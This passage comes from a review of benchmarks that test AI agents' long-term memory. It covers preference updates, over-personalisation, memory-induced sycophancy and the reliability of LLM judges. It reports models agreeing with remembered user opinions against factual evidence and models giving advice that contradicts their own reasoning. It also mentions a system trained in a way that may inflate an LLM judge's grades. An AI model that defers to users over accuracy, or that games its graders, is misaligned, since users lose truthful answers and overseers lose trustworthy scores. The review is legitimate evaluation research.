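Similar model rankings are therefore not enough to justify replacing free replies with multiple choice. In *Locomo-Plus*, two tests ranked models almost identically even though the scores were more than 40 points apart. A better check is to compare the formats pair by pair and count how often a model chooses the right option but then writes a reply that breaks the same preference.

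*CUE-Mem* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses four-option questions throughout, mainly to study evidence that nobody puts into words. Its synthetic users send photos and voice messages. For example, a user never mentions a cat, but cat supplies keep appearing at the edge of selfies and a cat meows in the background of recordings. Of the benchmark's 2,674 questions, 1,273 concern such implicit evidence.

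Implicit evidence is not the same thing as an implicit request. A question about which pet the user owns is a direct question, however well hidden the cat was. Only the personalised recommendations come close to unprompted use. The table shows accuracy in percent for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model that read text descriptions of the images and sounds:

| Task | No history, implicit | Full history, explicit | Full history, implicit | Evidence given in words, implicit | People with the full history, implicit |
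|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall of people and things | 23.8 | 80.1 | 27.0 | 93.8 | 84.7 |
| Long-term patterns | 22.6 | 80.4 | 38.9 | 81.2 | 82.1 |
| Personalised recommendations | 30.8 | 70.1 | 49.0 | 67.3 | 81.5 |

On recall with implicit evidence, the model did hardly better with the full history than without it. Hu and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to memory systems that fail to preserve and find subtle details, which is plausible for systems that search or summarise. But people who read the full history as text answered 84.7% of the same questions correctly, so the text must have contained most of the evidence, at least if they read the same descriptions as the model. More detailed descriptions recovered more of the evidence, but the number of tokens required grew rapidly.

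For recommendations, the gap between a model with no history and one with perfect evidence is the part of the score that memory can affect. The full history closed half of it:

(49.0 − 30.8) ÷ (67.3 − 30.8) = 0.50

Even with the evidence stated explicitly, the model chose wrongly about a third of the time, although it only had to recognise the correct recommendation among the options shown. People who saw only the evidence chose the answer marked correct 76.8% of the time, so some questions may have more than one defensible answer.

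Looking at which wrong options a system chose can also help. With Qwen3.6, the memory system MemoryOS got only 2.7% of the implicit recall questions right, where random guessing would give 25%. It got 99.6% on questions where the right answer was that the evidence was insufficient. It probably chose that kind of answer for nearly every question, as one would expect from a system that had stored very little.

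A low score on a test with four options is good evidence of a fault in the agent's memory or reasoning, provided the options are fair. A high score shows that the agent can recognise a suitable reply, but it is much weaker evidence that the agent would have written one.

### When a life event changes the preference

Sometimes the correct preference appears nowhere in the history, because the user never restated it after it changed. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a woman who enjoys Socratic philosophical discussion. After she becomes a chief executive, she prefers direct frameworks but never says so. Later she asks whether it is better to be respected or liked. An agent that answers with more questions has remembered the preference she stated but missed that it changed.

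A program decides how each simulated user's preferences change, and language models then write six months of conversation to match. The user mentions a related life event without naming the new preference, although some later conversations may show it. Each of the 4,245 questions offers five replies. If the preference has changed, one reply follows the old preference, so choosing it suggests that the model failed to update.

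Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest of the 25 models in the main comparison, at 52.8%, and ten models scored below the 20% expected from random guessing. These scores are hard to interpret because Li and colleagues kept only questions that five models had all answered wrongly without the history. This filter removes questions that are easy to guess, but it also favours questions whose right answer looks unattractive. GPT-5 scored only 15.4% even on preferences that had not changed.

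Comparisons within the benchmark are more informative, and they show a small effect. Every model did worse on changed preferences than on unchanged ones, by 2.7 points on average. When models were wrong about a changed preference, they chose the outdated reply 29.2% of the time, compared with the 25% expected if errors were spread evenly over the four wrong options. The 25% is a rough baseline, because some wrong replies are more appealing than others for reasons unrelated to memory. Models seem to hold on to old preferences, but most of their difficulty has other causes.

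A smaller experiment isolates the missing inference much better. For 200 questions, the researchers gave two newer models only the relevant conversations, with a median of 5,300 tokens. GPT-6 Astra scored 27.0% and Gemini 4 Argon 58.0%, slightly below their scores with the full history (28.5% and 63.5%), so trouble finding the evidence does not explain their errors. Adding one sentence in which the user states the change raised accuracy by 22 and 11 points, respectively. A paraphrase that did not name the new preference worked nearly as well, so the models were not just matching words. But even when told of the change, GPT-6 Astra would score only about 49%, so a missed inference can't explain many of its failures.

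Search did not help either. Given the ten turns that best matched the question's words, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42.2% on changed preferences, down from 52.1%. A conversation about a promotion, for example, contains nothing that resembles a question about being liked. The search found the conversation about the life event for 18.5% of the questions, while a random selection of the same size would have found it for 22.1%.

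The researchers also checked whether people would draw the inference expected of the models. They showed three people the old preference and the user's side of the conversation about the event. On 52 of 60 items, at least two of the three chose the intended new preference from five possibilities. This suggests that the inference was usually reasonable, though picking out a preference from one relevant conversation is easier than choosing a reply after six months of chat.

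To set how often preferences change in the simulation, Li and colleagues followed 160 people for 13 weeks and had them rate six related preferences before and after a planned new experience. Only 17.5% of the 470 experiences changed two or more of the six ratings by at least three points on a seven-point scale. Most of these experiences were presumably less significant than becoming a chief executive. Still, an agent that dropped old preferences after every new experience would usually be wrong. Asking the user would often be better than guessing, but a multiple-choice test can't show whether a model would have asked.

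Free replies show a similar problem. *TRACE* (2026), which presents a system for keeping agents' memories valid, gives the case of a user who first prefers familiar destinations and predictable outings, and later describes exploring unfamiliar neighbourhoods without a plan. The user then asks whether to buy tickets for a rigid six-hour guided tour. The system retrieved both memories, which would have earned it full marks on a test of retrieval, but it never inferred that the later one replaced the earlier one, and its advice still relied on the old preference.

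Live chats with simulated users also make agents hard to compare, because no two agents end up with the same history. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) therefore replays each of 20 preference changes from a fixed transcript. Every memory system receives the change at the same point and in the same words, so differences in what the user said cannot explain the results.

### Forgetting, a missed connection or a reasonable choice?

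*Locomo-Plus* marks three different cases as the same failure. If an agent answers the message about once ignoring the consequences with "It sounds as though you've grown a lot," it may have lost the remark about diabetes, or it may have had the remark in its prompt and missed the connection. It may also have seen the connection but left out a cousin's illness because nobody had brought it up, which many people would consider tactful.

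Asking about the same fact directly, as Feng and colleagues do, shows whether the agent has lost it completely. But a correct answer does not show that the agent had the fact available when it wrote the reply, because a direct question is a much better search query than a picnic request. They therefore looked more closely at 722 cases in which Mem0, running on GPT-4o-mini, recalled a preference and then failed to act on it. They repeated each request with the original conversation in the prompt. If the reply now passed, they blamed retrieval. If it failed again, they put the preference itself into the prompt, for example "This user has a pollen allergy". A reply that passed only then counted as a failure of comprehension, and one that still failed as a failure of application:

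| Stage that failed | Explicit (273 cases) | Incidental (168 cases) | Inferential (281 cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 48.7% | 11.3% | 24.9% |
| Comprehension | 34.8% | 69.6% | 60.9% |
| Application | 16.5% | 19.0% | 14.2% |

Nearly half of the failures with explicit preferences occurred in retrieval, even though the system could find the same facts when asked for them directly. So a good score on direct questions does not show that retrieval works for ordinary requests.

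"Comprehension" is a questionable label for the explicit cases. A model hardly needs help to understand from "every spring I get hay fever from pollen" that the user has a pollen allergy. Adding the allergy to the prompt as a separate statement also singles it out from the rest of the conversation as worth considering. Many of these failures probably come from missing the allergy's relevance to a picnic. The categories also depend on GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model, and a different model might have very different weaknesses.

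In the test by Jia and colleagues, DeepSeek-V4-Pro used the right memories in only about half of its replies. The rate was 63.6% for the rules of the fictional world, 61.5% for the character's own principles, 53.8% for facts, 42.6% for the state of the relationship and 20.0% for the user's preferences. A rule of the fictional world nearly always applies, but a preference may not fit the moment, so the model also has to work out whether it does.

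Another experiment supports the idea that noticing when a memory is relevant is a separate skill from recall. When the researchers replaced MindMem's specially trained model with a general-purpose one, accuracy on direct questions fell only from 82.6% to 80.4%, but use of memory in replies fell from 59.0% to 41.9%. Some of the 17-point drop may again reflect a style that LLM judges prefer.

A model's written reasoning can sometimes show what it had worked out. In *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* (2026), a user returns after a break of one or four months, when an appointment they had discussed is already over. The paper describes 116 episodes in which the model noted in its reasoning that the date had passed, then told the user to prepare for the appointment anyway. These episodes show that a model can remember an appointment, infer that it is over, and still give unreasonable advice, but they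 do not show how often this happens. Giving agents the current date before they replied reduced advice to prepare for a past appointment from 73 to 32 of 124 cases, so many of the other errors arose because the agent had not checked the date.

A reasonable decision to leave a memory out is the hardest case to recognise, because the agent's reply gives no evidence that it has the memory. Jia and colleagues describe a user who once preferred to be alone when upset and who has recently talked about being nervous before an interview. When this user says they feel low, an agent could draw on the first memory by giving them space, or on the second by asking about the interview. The researchers consider asking about the interview better, and they may be right, but an agent that gives the user space hasn't necessarily forgotten anything. Researchers could find out which omissions are normal by having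 people answer the same messages with the history in front of them. If half of these people never mentioned the interview, a score of 50% for an agent would be no cause for concern.

*PairPref* (2026) tests whether a model overlooked a user's preference or considered it and set it aside. The model chooses among four replies: one follows the preference, one answers an unrelated task, and two depart from the preference. Those two may even recommend the same thing, but only one acknowledges the departure. Choosing that reply shows that the model took the preference into account. The benchmark also has a free-reply version, where a departure without comment is still hard to interpret.

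## When should an agent leave a memory unused?

Suppose the user with the nut allergy asks an agent how to reset her router, and the agent explains the steps and then reminds her to avoid nuts. Direct QA cannot reveal this habit, because each question either has an answer in the history, so the agent should use a memory, or has none, so it should abstain. Abstention questions come closest to testing restraint, because the agent may wrongly use a similar fact, such as giving the name of Ana's dog when asked for the name of Ben's. But the user is still asking about the past, and the agent only has to notice that the fact is missing. Tests of unprompted use mostly have the same gap. Each request comes with a memory that should shape the reply, so an agent that worked every memory into every reply could do very well.

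A memory can be unwanted because it is wrong or outdated, because it is irrelevant, or because it is unwelcome at that moment, and these faults need different tests. Suppose the user later tells the agent that her doctor has ruled out the allergy. If the agent still leaves nuts out of her cake, it is relying on an outdated memory, and a tester can catch this with a history that contains the correction. The reminder in the router reply is true but irrelevant. To detect that, the tester needs a request unrelated to the memory and, ideally, a reply from the same model without memory for comparison.

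A memory can be true, current and on topic but still unwelcome. A user who has just been turned down for a job and asks for ideas for a quiet evening may not want the agent to bring up the interview she was nervous about. An answer key can't determine whether the reminder is welcome, so the tester has to ask people how they would feel about the reply.

### How MemSyco-Bench turns a preference into a test

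Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy. Usually the user states an opinion in the current message and the model goes along with it. Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MemSyco-Bench*, study a version in which the opinion comes from an earlier conversation. The memory system puts it back into the prompt, so even a neutral question can get a biased answer. Their benchmark has five categories:

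- Objective facts: the question has a factual answer, and the user's past beliefs or tastes are not evidence for it.
- Scope: a preference that holds in one setting does not carry over to the present one.
- Conflict between memory and evidence: the user's habitual choice is worse for the current task than an alternative.
- Choice of the valid memory: the user has changed a preference, and the agent should follow the new one.
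- Personal use: the user wants something to their own taste, so the agent should use the memory.

Because of the personal-use category, an agent can't do well simply by ignoring everything it remembers.

For each item, the researchers first define the rule it should test, including the task, the possible answers and the role the memory may play. They then write the memory as an ordinary trace of habit or experience, not an obvious falsehood, and build the question around it. They record both the right answer and the answer an agent would give if it followed the memory too far. Two simulated speakers, who see neither the right answer nor the category, then produce a conversation of about ten turns that contains the memory. The history is short to keep retrieval easy, and the final question contains no instruction to be objective or to ignore anything.

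In one scope item, the user usually travels as cheaply as possible, but is now planning a trip with tired parents and must allow for knee pain. The agent should suggest a direct or accessible route. In one conflict item, the user likes a program called Model Atlas because it is familiar and quick to set up. The task is to summarise finance reports, and the conversation contains evidence that Model Boreal preserves figures better and needs fewer corrections. An agent that recommends Atlas has given the user's preference more weight than this evidence.

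### Deference or missing information?

These are accuracies in percent for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with the whole conversation in its prompt or with one of seven memory systems:

| Set-up | Objective facts | Scope | Conflict | Valid memory | Personal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 74.3 | – | – | – | – |
| Whole conversation | 61.7 | 79.0 | 59.7 | 77.7 | 60.3 |
| Simple retrieval | 59.3 | 79.0 | 84.3 | 78.3 | 49.0 |
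| A-Mem | 61.1 | 83.0 | 82.6 | 73.4 | 58.3 |
| Mem0 | 63.4 | 28.0 | 41.7 | 56.9 | 55.3 |
| MemoryBank | 59.0 | 80.0 | 52.7 | 74.3 | 48.7 |
| MemGPT | 56.3 | 69.7 | 34.7 | 74.6 | 38.3 |
| SuperMemory | 59.3 | 74.3 | 0.7 | 73.4 | 42.3 |
| LightMem | 58.7 | 33.3 | 4.3 | 51.4 | 35.0 |

Most of the scores are multiples of a third of a point, which suggests that each category has about 300 items. With that many items, a gap of three or four points between two systems could be chance.

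The results on objective facts are the clearest evidence of harm. Every kind of memory lowered accuracy, by 11 to 18 points. The share of replies that gave the wrong answer suggested by the memory rose from 18.7% without memory to between 32.0% and 42.7% with it. The 18.7% must be mistakes the model would make anyway, such as common misconceptions, because it had no memory to defer to. Memory therefore added 13 to 24 points. All seven memory systems also made GPT-4o mini less accurate, but giving it the whole conversation raised its accuracy from 49.7% to 54.0%.

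*Recalling Too Well* reports a larger effect of memory systems on sycophancy than *MemSyco-Bench* does. On scientific questions, the memory systems Mem0, MemOS and Zep showed two to four times as much strict sycophancy as a model that read the chat history. In *MemSyco-Bench*, the sycophancy rate on objective facts with a memory system was at most about 1.4 times the rate with the whole conversation, for both DeepSeek-V4-Flash and the much smaller Qwen3-8B. The two studies use different questions and measures, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

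Mem0 probably scored low on scope because it had lost details on which the right answer depended, such as the knee pain. Xiang and colleagues instead attribute the drop, from 79.0% when the model read the whole conversation to 28.0% with Mem0, to a failure to control the influence of memory. But the share of replies that followed the memory too far rose only from 17.0% to 21.0%. Another 51% of Mem0's replies were wrong for some other reason, compared with 4% when the model read the whole conversation.

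Lost information also explains some of the worst scores on conflict. With Qwen3-8B, LightMem retrieved the user's preference without the evidence against it in 89.0% of cases, which left the model nothing to weigh against the preference. A-Mem is a fairer test because it retrieved both in every case, yet Qwen3-8B still chose correctly in only 25.9% of cases. DeepSeek-V4-Flash chose correctly in 82.6% of cases with A-Mem, so a stronger model can usually weigh a preference against evidence when it has both.

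Outdated memories cause similar problems. When Mem0 retrieved only the user's new preference, Qwen3-8B answered 53.1% of the questions correctly. When Mem0 also retrieved the old preference, accuracy was 26.4%. The two figures come from different questions, so the old memory may not account for the whole difference.

### Can an instruction fix it?

The researchers also told DeepSeek-V4-Flash to use preferences only when relevant and never to let them override evidence. With the whole conversation in the prompt, this raised accuracy in the conflict category by 31.6 points. Accuracy in the personal use category fell by 13 to 21 points across the set-ups, so the model had become cautious about memories it should have used. Averaged over the five categories, the instruction raised accuracy by 5.2 points when the prompt contained the whole conversation, but lowered it slightly for all three memory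 systems tested.

Asking "Are you sure?" after the first answer was worse, lowering average accuracy by 10 to 28 points. Xiang and colleagues suggest that the question reinforces answers shaped by memory. It is hard to see how that would explain the drop of 22 to 46 points in personal use, where following the memory is correct. A simpler explanation is that the model responded as if the question meant it had made a mistake, and abandoned correct answers.

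### True memories in replies about something else

In *OP-Bench*, Hu, Long and colleagues (2026) test for over-personalisation, in which an agent brings personal details into replies that don't need them. They treat one speaker in each LoCoMo conversation as the user and the other as the assistant, and generate 1,700 test items for 20 users. Of the 418 items on irrelevance, 318 are questions unrelated to the user's interests. For example, a user who often talks about cooking asks how HTTP differs from HTTPS. The other 100, called baiting questions, only look related to the user's interests. The same user might ask how restaurant kitchens pass fire inspections, which has nothing to do with their own cooking.

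Another 400 items test sycophancy, including whether the agent agrees that it remembers something that never happened. The remaining 882 test repetition. For these, Hu and colleagues ask a series of different questions about one of the user's interests, convert the replies into vectors and calculate:

repetition score = 1 − (average similarity between pairs of replies)

A higher score means more varied replies. This measure is the least convincing part of the benchmark. The questions concern things the user likes, so some personal detail may be appropriate in every reply, and such details would make the replies more alike and lower the score.

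The table shows scores out of 100 for GPT-4o-mini. Higher scores mean less over-personalisation, and the last column is accuracy on LoCoMo under an LLM judge:

| Memory system | Unrelated questions | Baiting questions | OP-Bench overall | LoCoMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9 | 99.6 | 83.1 | – |
| Simple retrieval | 77.6 | 59.0 | 56.0 | 48.7 |
| Mem0 | 48.2 | 46.2 | 46.3 | 6.1 |
| MemOS | 42.7 | 36.6 | 41.9 | 77.9 |
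| MemU | 38.0 | 37.4 | 40.5 | 56.8 |

A model without memory scores near-perfectly on irrelevance because it has no personal details to bring in, just as an empty memory scores best on abstention. Even so, adding memory caused a large drop in the overall score, between 26% and 61% across all the models.

Agents use irrelevant memories partly because memory systems return something even when nothing fits. For unrelated questions, the systems retrieved many memories, most with low similarity to the question. Requiring a minimum similarity would keep many of these out of the prompt. It would not help with baiting questions, where the retrieved memories closely resemble the question (about 80% similarity for MemU), so the model itself has to identify them as irrelevant.

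Some of the faults that *OP-Bench* measures occur even without a memory system. When users referred to things that had never happened, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored only 26.4 with no memory system, and between 14.0 and 17.1 with one.

*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) puts a list of 4 to 16 memories directly into the prompt, as many commercial assistants do, so it doesn't test retrieval. It has 200 items on memories that leak into an unrelated topic, 200 on sycophancy, and 100 in which the memories are useful. Across 18 models, the median failure rate was 53% for leakage and 97% for sycophancy. Leakage was worst from memories about education into questions about health.

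These rates are a poor estimate of how often ordinary users encounter such failures, because a search program repeatedly rewrote the memories and questions and kept the versions that made three target models fail most clearly. The researchers then tested the items on three other models and had people review them for realism. The median of 97% therefore shows that there are plausible cases in which nearly every model fails.

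### Memories that are welcome but not required

A memory can also be helpful without being necessary. *StratMem-Bench* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) covers this case with 657 moments in conversations with virtual characters. At each moment, the model has to choose from a pool of about nine memories. Annotators have marked each memory as required, supportive or irrelevant for the user's current message, but the model doesn't see these labels. For example, a memory of the character moving to a new city is required if the user asks where the character lives, supportive if the user asks how life has been, and irrelevant if the user asks about music.

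A reply passes the strict test if it uses every required memory, at least one supportive memory where there are any, and no irrelevant ones. Papernotes' *StratMem-Bench*, a summary of the paper, lists these pass rates in percent, along with a score for how readily each model uses supportive memories and its rate of irrelevant use:

| Model | Only required memories | Only supportive memories | Both | Use of supportive memories | Irrelevant use |
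|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-chat | 90.0 | 46.2 | 41.7 | 51.9 | 7.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.0 | 57.6 | 41.9 | 56.0 | 13.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 90.0 | 53.0 | 47.0 | 62.5 | 15.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 78.0 | 49.2 | 48.2 | 73.3 | 32.0 |

(Besides the required or supportive memories, each pool also contains irrelevant ones.)

The strict test fails replies for saying too little as well as for bringing in irrelevant memories, so the drop from around 90% to below 50% may not be entirely a failure of restraint. If the user asks where the character lives, a reply that only names the city may be good and still fail because it leaves out a supportive memory. The last two columns are more informative because they measure the use of supportive and irrelevant memories separately. Across the six models in the summary, the two measures have a rank correlation of 0.94, so models that volunteered more supportive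 memories also tended to bring in more irrelevant ones.

None of the three labels covers a memory that is relevant but unwelcome. It is the least tested of the three faults, and most of the evidence comes from real use. In MemUse, for example, eight mistimed recalls were associated with lower satisfaction, but not significantly. *OP-Bench*'s repetition items come close to testing this fault, since a user may enjoy one reference to their hobby and be tired of it by the fifth, but similarity between replies doesn't show when that happens. A better test would have the same agent raise the same memory at different moments, then ask users whether they minded.

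### Do systems with better recall show less restraint?

*OP-Bench* gives some support to the idea that better recall comes with less restraint. MemOS and MemU answered more LoCoMo questions than simple retrieval did, and over-personalised more. Hu and colleagues conclude that more sophisticated memory systems tend to over-personalise more. But MemOS had much better recall than MemU with about the same restraint, and Mem0 had by far the worst recall yet still showed less restraint than simple retrieval. The rank correlation between recall and restraint is −0.6, which could easily be chance with only four systems. Mem0's 6.1% on LoCoMo is also suspiciously low. Jia and colleagues measured 85.2% with a newer version and a stronger model, but those differences seem unlikely to fully explain such a large gap.

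*MemSyco-Bench* has no separate recall score, but an agent needs recall to do well on personal use. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the memory systems that were better at personal use also tended to be better at resisting memories on objective facts (rank correlation 0.86). With Qwen3-8B, the correlation was 0.36. Seven systems are too few to establish a general rule, and their scores on objective facts are close together, but these results show no sign that getting better at ignoring memories makes a system worse at using them. In *PersistBench*, success with helpful memories was only weakly correlated with avoiding harmful ones. GPT-5.2 had the lowest failure rates on leakage and sycophancy, while Claude Opus 4.5 was best at using helpful memories.

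Making a given system more cautious about using memories can also make it worse at using them when they are needed. In *OP-Bench*, the filters that reduced over-personalisation most, by up to 20%, also lowered LoCoMo scores by up to 8.5%. The cautious instruction in *MemSyco-Bench* similarly hurt personal use. The problem seems to be more how readily a system mentions memories than how much it can recall, and a blanket instruction changes that readiness for good and bad uses alike.

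Deciding case by case whether to use a memory could avoid this. The model that selects memories in MindMem can select none, and Jia and colleagues included training examples where that was the correct choice. But all of their test moments call for a memory, so the results cannot show whether the model learned when to select none.

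## How reliably can open-ended memory use be scored?

Scores for free replies are reliable enough to detect large differences between agents, but usually not small ones. People disagree more about whether a reply shows memory than about whether an answer is correct, and an LLM judge can hardly be more reliable than the people it is checked against. Raters agree more when they look for one particular detail. Measuring user satisfaction requires no judge, but memory seems to matter in so few sessions that comparing two agents could take more than 100,000 ratings of each.

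### A yes-or-no verdict

Sumida and colleagues gave MemUse's judge no rubric for deciding whether a reply shows memory, because they wanted to know how a reply appears to a reader. Each rater therefore has to choose a threshold. Suppose the agent answers the birthday cake request with "Here's a recipe that should be safe for you." One rater will take "safe for you" as a sign that the agent remembers the allergy, while another will object that any cautious assistant could have written it.

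The kappa of 0.57 between MemUse's two human raters comes from only 56 replies, so its 95% interval runs from 0.34 to 0.78. The LLM judge and one of the raters each accepted 29 of the 56 replies, but the kappa between them was only 0.21. This implies that they disagreed on 22 replies, with each accepting 11 that the other rejected. A judge can therefore match a human rater's overall acceptance rate while being wrong about many individual replies.

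Such errors also shrink the differences between agents. If the judge accepts a share *s* of the replies that really show memory and a share *f* of those that do not, then:

measured difference = (*s* − *f*) × true difference

If that rater's verdicts are correct, *s* is 18/29 and *f* is 11/27, so *s* − *f* is 0.21. An agent that showed memory 50 percentage points more often than another would then appear to lead by only 11 points, or by 21 if the other rater's verdicts are correct. These are rough estimates from few replies, but they suggest that the nearly flat scores across MemUse's memory conditions could hide larger differences.

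Agreement between LLM judges provides little evidence about this problem. GPT-5.5 gave the same verdict as MemUse's judge, GPT-5.4-nano, on 53 of the 56 replies, far more often than either person did. Both models come from the same company and may share a threshold.

Agreement is higher when the question is narrower. When the same study asked whether a reply contained one particular fact, the two human raters agreed with a kappa of 0.70, and the LLM judge agreed with them at 0.62 and 0.65. Some of the reliability of direct QA therefore comes from asking the judge a precise question, which a test of free replies can also do.

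Jia and colleagues provide the most direct comparison of the two kinds of test. Their ten annotators labelled 30 direct answers as well as the 60 ordinary replies mentioned earlier. The LLM judge matched the majority on 28 of the answers (kappa 0.86) and 48 of the replies (kappa 0.60). With so few items, the gap in raw agreement could be due to chance, but the annotators also agreed with one another less on replies (0.61) than on answers (0.85). The agreement of over 97% on LongMemEval's answers is also consistent with direct answers being easier to score, although judges of direct answers can fail badly too, as the vague answers accepted on LoCoMo showed.

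### Grades on several criteria

A graded rubric can distinguish faults that a yes-or-no verdict combines. *MADial-Bench* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) uses one for memories that an emotion should bring to mind. The benchmark has 160 dialogues between an assistant and two simulated children, Bart and Lisa. In 60, the child mentions something connected with a past event. In the other 100, the child is happy, sad, anxious or disappointed, and the assistant has to recall a helpful memory unprompted. For example, Lisa misses her grandparents, and the model reply reminds her of the silver necklace they gave her for Christmas.

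Human raters scored each reply from 0 to 3 on naturalness, style, use of memory, skill at emotional support, and effect on the child's mood. For use of memory, a reply earned one point for choosing a relevant memory, one for getting the details right, and one for not repeating the memory. A reply that mentioned the necklace but wrongly called it gold would lose only the point for details.

Averaging the criteria brings back the dilution problem, because gains on other criteria can hide a drop in memory use. The chat model Doubao scored 2.53 for use of memory when the prompt contained only the right memory, and 0.90 when it also contained four irrelevant ones. Yet its average over the five criteria rose from 2.23 to 2.30, because He and colleagues had also changed the instructions to stress naturalness and style.

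The criteria also overlap. He et al. found that replies that used memory better also showed more skill at emotional support, and they conclude that memory helps with support. But under their guidelines for good support, the assistant should mention a relevant past event when the child is happy. A reply that mentions none then cannot fully follow the guidelines, so the scoring itself produces part of the correlation. Testing whether memory makes a reply more comforting would require raters to use a definition of comfort that does not include memory.

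In the study by He et al., the raters' scores had an average rank correlation of 0.55 when the researchers supplied the right memory, with or without irrelevant ones. The correlation fell to 0.41 when the memories came from a search, the most realistic condition. The researchers also tried GPT-4 as a judge but rejected it because it forgot the criteria and reasoned badly. Newer judges are probably better. Zhang and Traum (2026) found that human and LLM judgements of retrieval-based dialogue agreed closely, while both diverged from word-overlap scores.

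LLM judges now often score open-ended conversations. *Interactive Memory Learning for Long-Term Conversations* (Ke, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tests ICML, a memory system that learns from feedback what to store and when to use it, on Multi-Session Chat and two other collections of long conversations. An LLM judge scores engagingness, humanness, coherence, consistency and memorability from 1 to 5. Crowdworkers rated the Korean chatbot on the same five qualities in 2022, but the LLM judge reads the conversations instead of taking part in them.

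In one comparison, ICML averaged between 4.68 and 4.88 out of 5, so a better system could score only slightly higher. Its BLEU scores on the same data sets were between 1% and 3%, so its replies look excellent on one measure and very poor on the other.

The judge's scores are also somewhat circular. During training, an LLM graded ICML's replies for relevance, fluency, use of memory and tone, and the system learned to get higher grades. A judge with similar criteria could give ICML higher scores even if users would not prefer it.

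### The better of two replies

Choosing between two replies is easier than giving one an absolute grade, because the rater does not need a fixed threshold. Ke and colleagues had five in-house evaluators compare ICML with THEANINE, the strongest rival system, on 50 samples from each of the three data sets. The evaluators preferred ICML's replies in 66% of comparisons and its retrieved memories in 70%. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.65 for replies and 0.68 for memories.

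The published 95% interval for the 66% is 60.5% to 71.5%, but five votes on the same sample are not independent. With the 150 samples as the unit, the interval would be about 58% to 74%, still clearly above half. The human votes are better evidence for ICML than the judge's grades. Ke and colleagues also take the votes as confirmation of those grades, since people and the LLM judge both preferred ICML. But they do not report how often the judge and the evaluators agreed, and the two can prefer the same system overall while disagreeing about many individual replies.

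A choice between two replies can also register the cost of overusing memory. In *MADial-Bench*, annotators saw each model's replies with and without memory and chose the more intimate one, meaning the one more like a close friend's:

| Model | Memory preferred | Tie | No memory preferred | Use-of-memory score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 61.9% | 28.8% | 9.4% | 1.60 |
| Qwen2-72B | 56.3% | 28.8% | 15.0% | 1.73 |
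| GLM-4 | 55.0% | 19.4% | 25.6% | 2.33 |
| Doubao | 44.4% | 34.4% | 21.3% | 0.54 |

GLM-4 scored by far the highest for use of memory, yet annotators preferred its reply without memory in a quarter of cases, more often than for any other model in the table. He et al. note that it put too much memory into its replies. Still, the definition of intimacy includes familiarity with the user, so replies with memory had an advantage from the start.

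Guo and colleagues had two LLM judges make such comparisons. They developed Reconsider, a set of instructions that tells a companion to check whether a memory is still valid, permitted and useful now, and then to ignore it, let it shape the reply silently, mention it or ask first. Five models replied to 80 scenarios with and without these instructions, which gave 400 pairs. The judges did not know which reply was which. The result is a net margin:

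net margin = (wins − losses) ÷ all pairs

One judge favoured Reconsider by 15 points (60 more wins than losses) and the other by 23 (92 more). The advantage was statistically clear for three of the five models, but not for GPT or Claude. No users took part in the comparison, and Guo and colleagues do not claim that users prefer the new replies.

A preference between two agents doesn't measure how well either one performs. An agent that ignores a user's nut allergy in 80% of replies will still beat one that ignores it in 95%, though neither is safe to trust. Tests of safety-relevant memories therefore need a minimum passing score as well as a comparison.

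The table puts the agreement figures side by side. Values are kappas unless stated otherwise:

| What raters decided | People with each other | LLM judge with people |
|---|---|---|
| Is this direct answer correct? (Jia and colleagues) | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Does this reply use the memory? (Jia and colleagues) | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Does this reply contain one given fact? (Sumida and colleagues) | 0.70 | 0.62 and 0.65 |
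| Does this reply show memory? (Sumida and colleagues) | 0.57 | 0.21 and 0.43 |
| Which reply is better? (Ke and colleagues) | 0.65 | – |
| How many points out of 3? (He and colleagues) | 0.41 to 0.55 (rank correlation) | – |

The rows come from different replies and raters, and rank correlations can't be compared directly with kappas, so small differences between studies aren't meaningful. The two within-study comparisons are more informative, and in both, raters agreed more on the more specific question.

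### What LLM judges favour

Random disagreement between judges makes real differences look smaller, but bias can create differences that do not exist. Bias is a particular concern when LLMs score memory use because replies that mention a memory are often longer, warmer and more confident, and LLM judges may favor those qualities.

*AudioJudge* (2025) measured how length affected judge models' preferences between paired spoken replies that people had rated equal. Every judge tended to prefer the reply with the longer transcript when the difference was at least five tokens. The best judge's ranking of whole systems still correlated above 0.9 with people's ranking, because such ties made up only about 20% of the data and the bias did not favour any particular system. A memory test may not meet either condition, because the two replies are often close in quality and the system that mentions more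 memories will usually write longer ones.

No single correction for length would suit every judge. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), most of the five models preferred longer text, but Claude Sonnet 4 preferred concise text. All five could recognise when the longer version was more complete. A detailed rubric seems to help. Judges given one in *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* (2025) could tell informative content from padding and penalised factual errors heavily.

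LLM judges may also undervalue the way people talk. *MTalk-Bench* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared human replies with those of ten speech models in spoken dialogue. Human evaluators ranked the human replies fifth of the eleven, while the three LLM judges ranked them ninth, tenth and last. The ratings were close together, so the exact ranks are uncertain, but all three judges placed the human replies lower than the human evaluators did. The paper also reports length and position biases in LLM judges, and length may explain part of the gap. If so, a judge could mark down a short, natural reply that leaves out the nuts and reward one that mentions the allergy.

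Evidence that judges prefer their own outputs is more mixed. In that contest, GPT-4o Realtime ranked itself first while people ranked it fourth, but Gemini 2.5 Pro also ranked it first, so self-preference may not explain the result. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found that judges gave their own outputs higher scores on tasks that combine text with other media. *Judging the Judges* found that judges' preferences between model families varied and did not always favour their own family. In dialogue about memories, Guo and colleagues found scoring differences linked to model family even though the judges did not know which model had written a reply.

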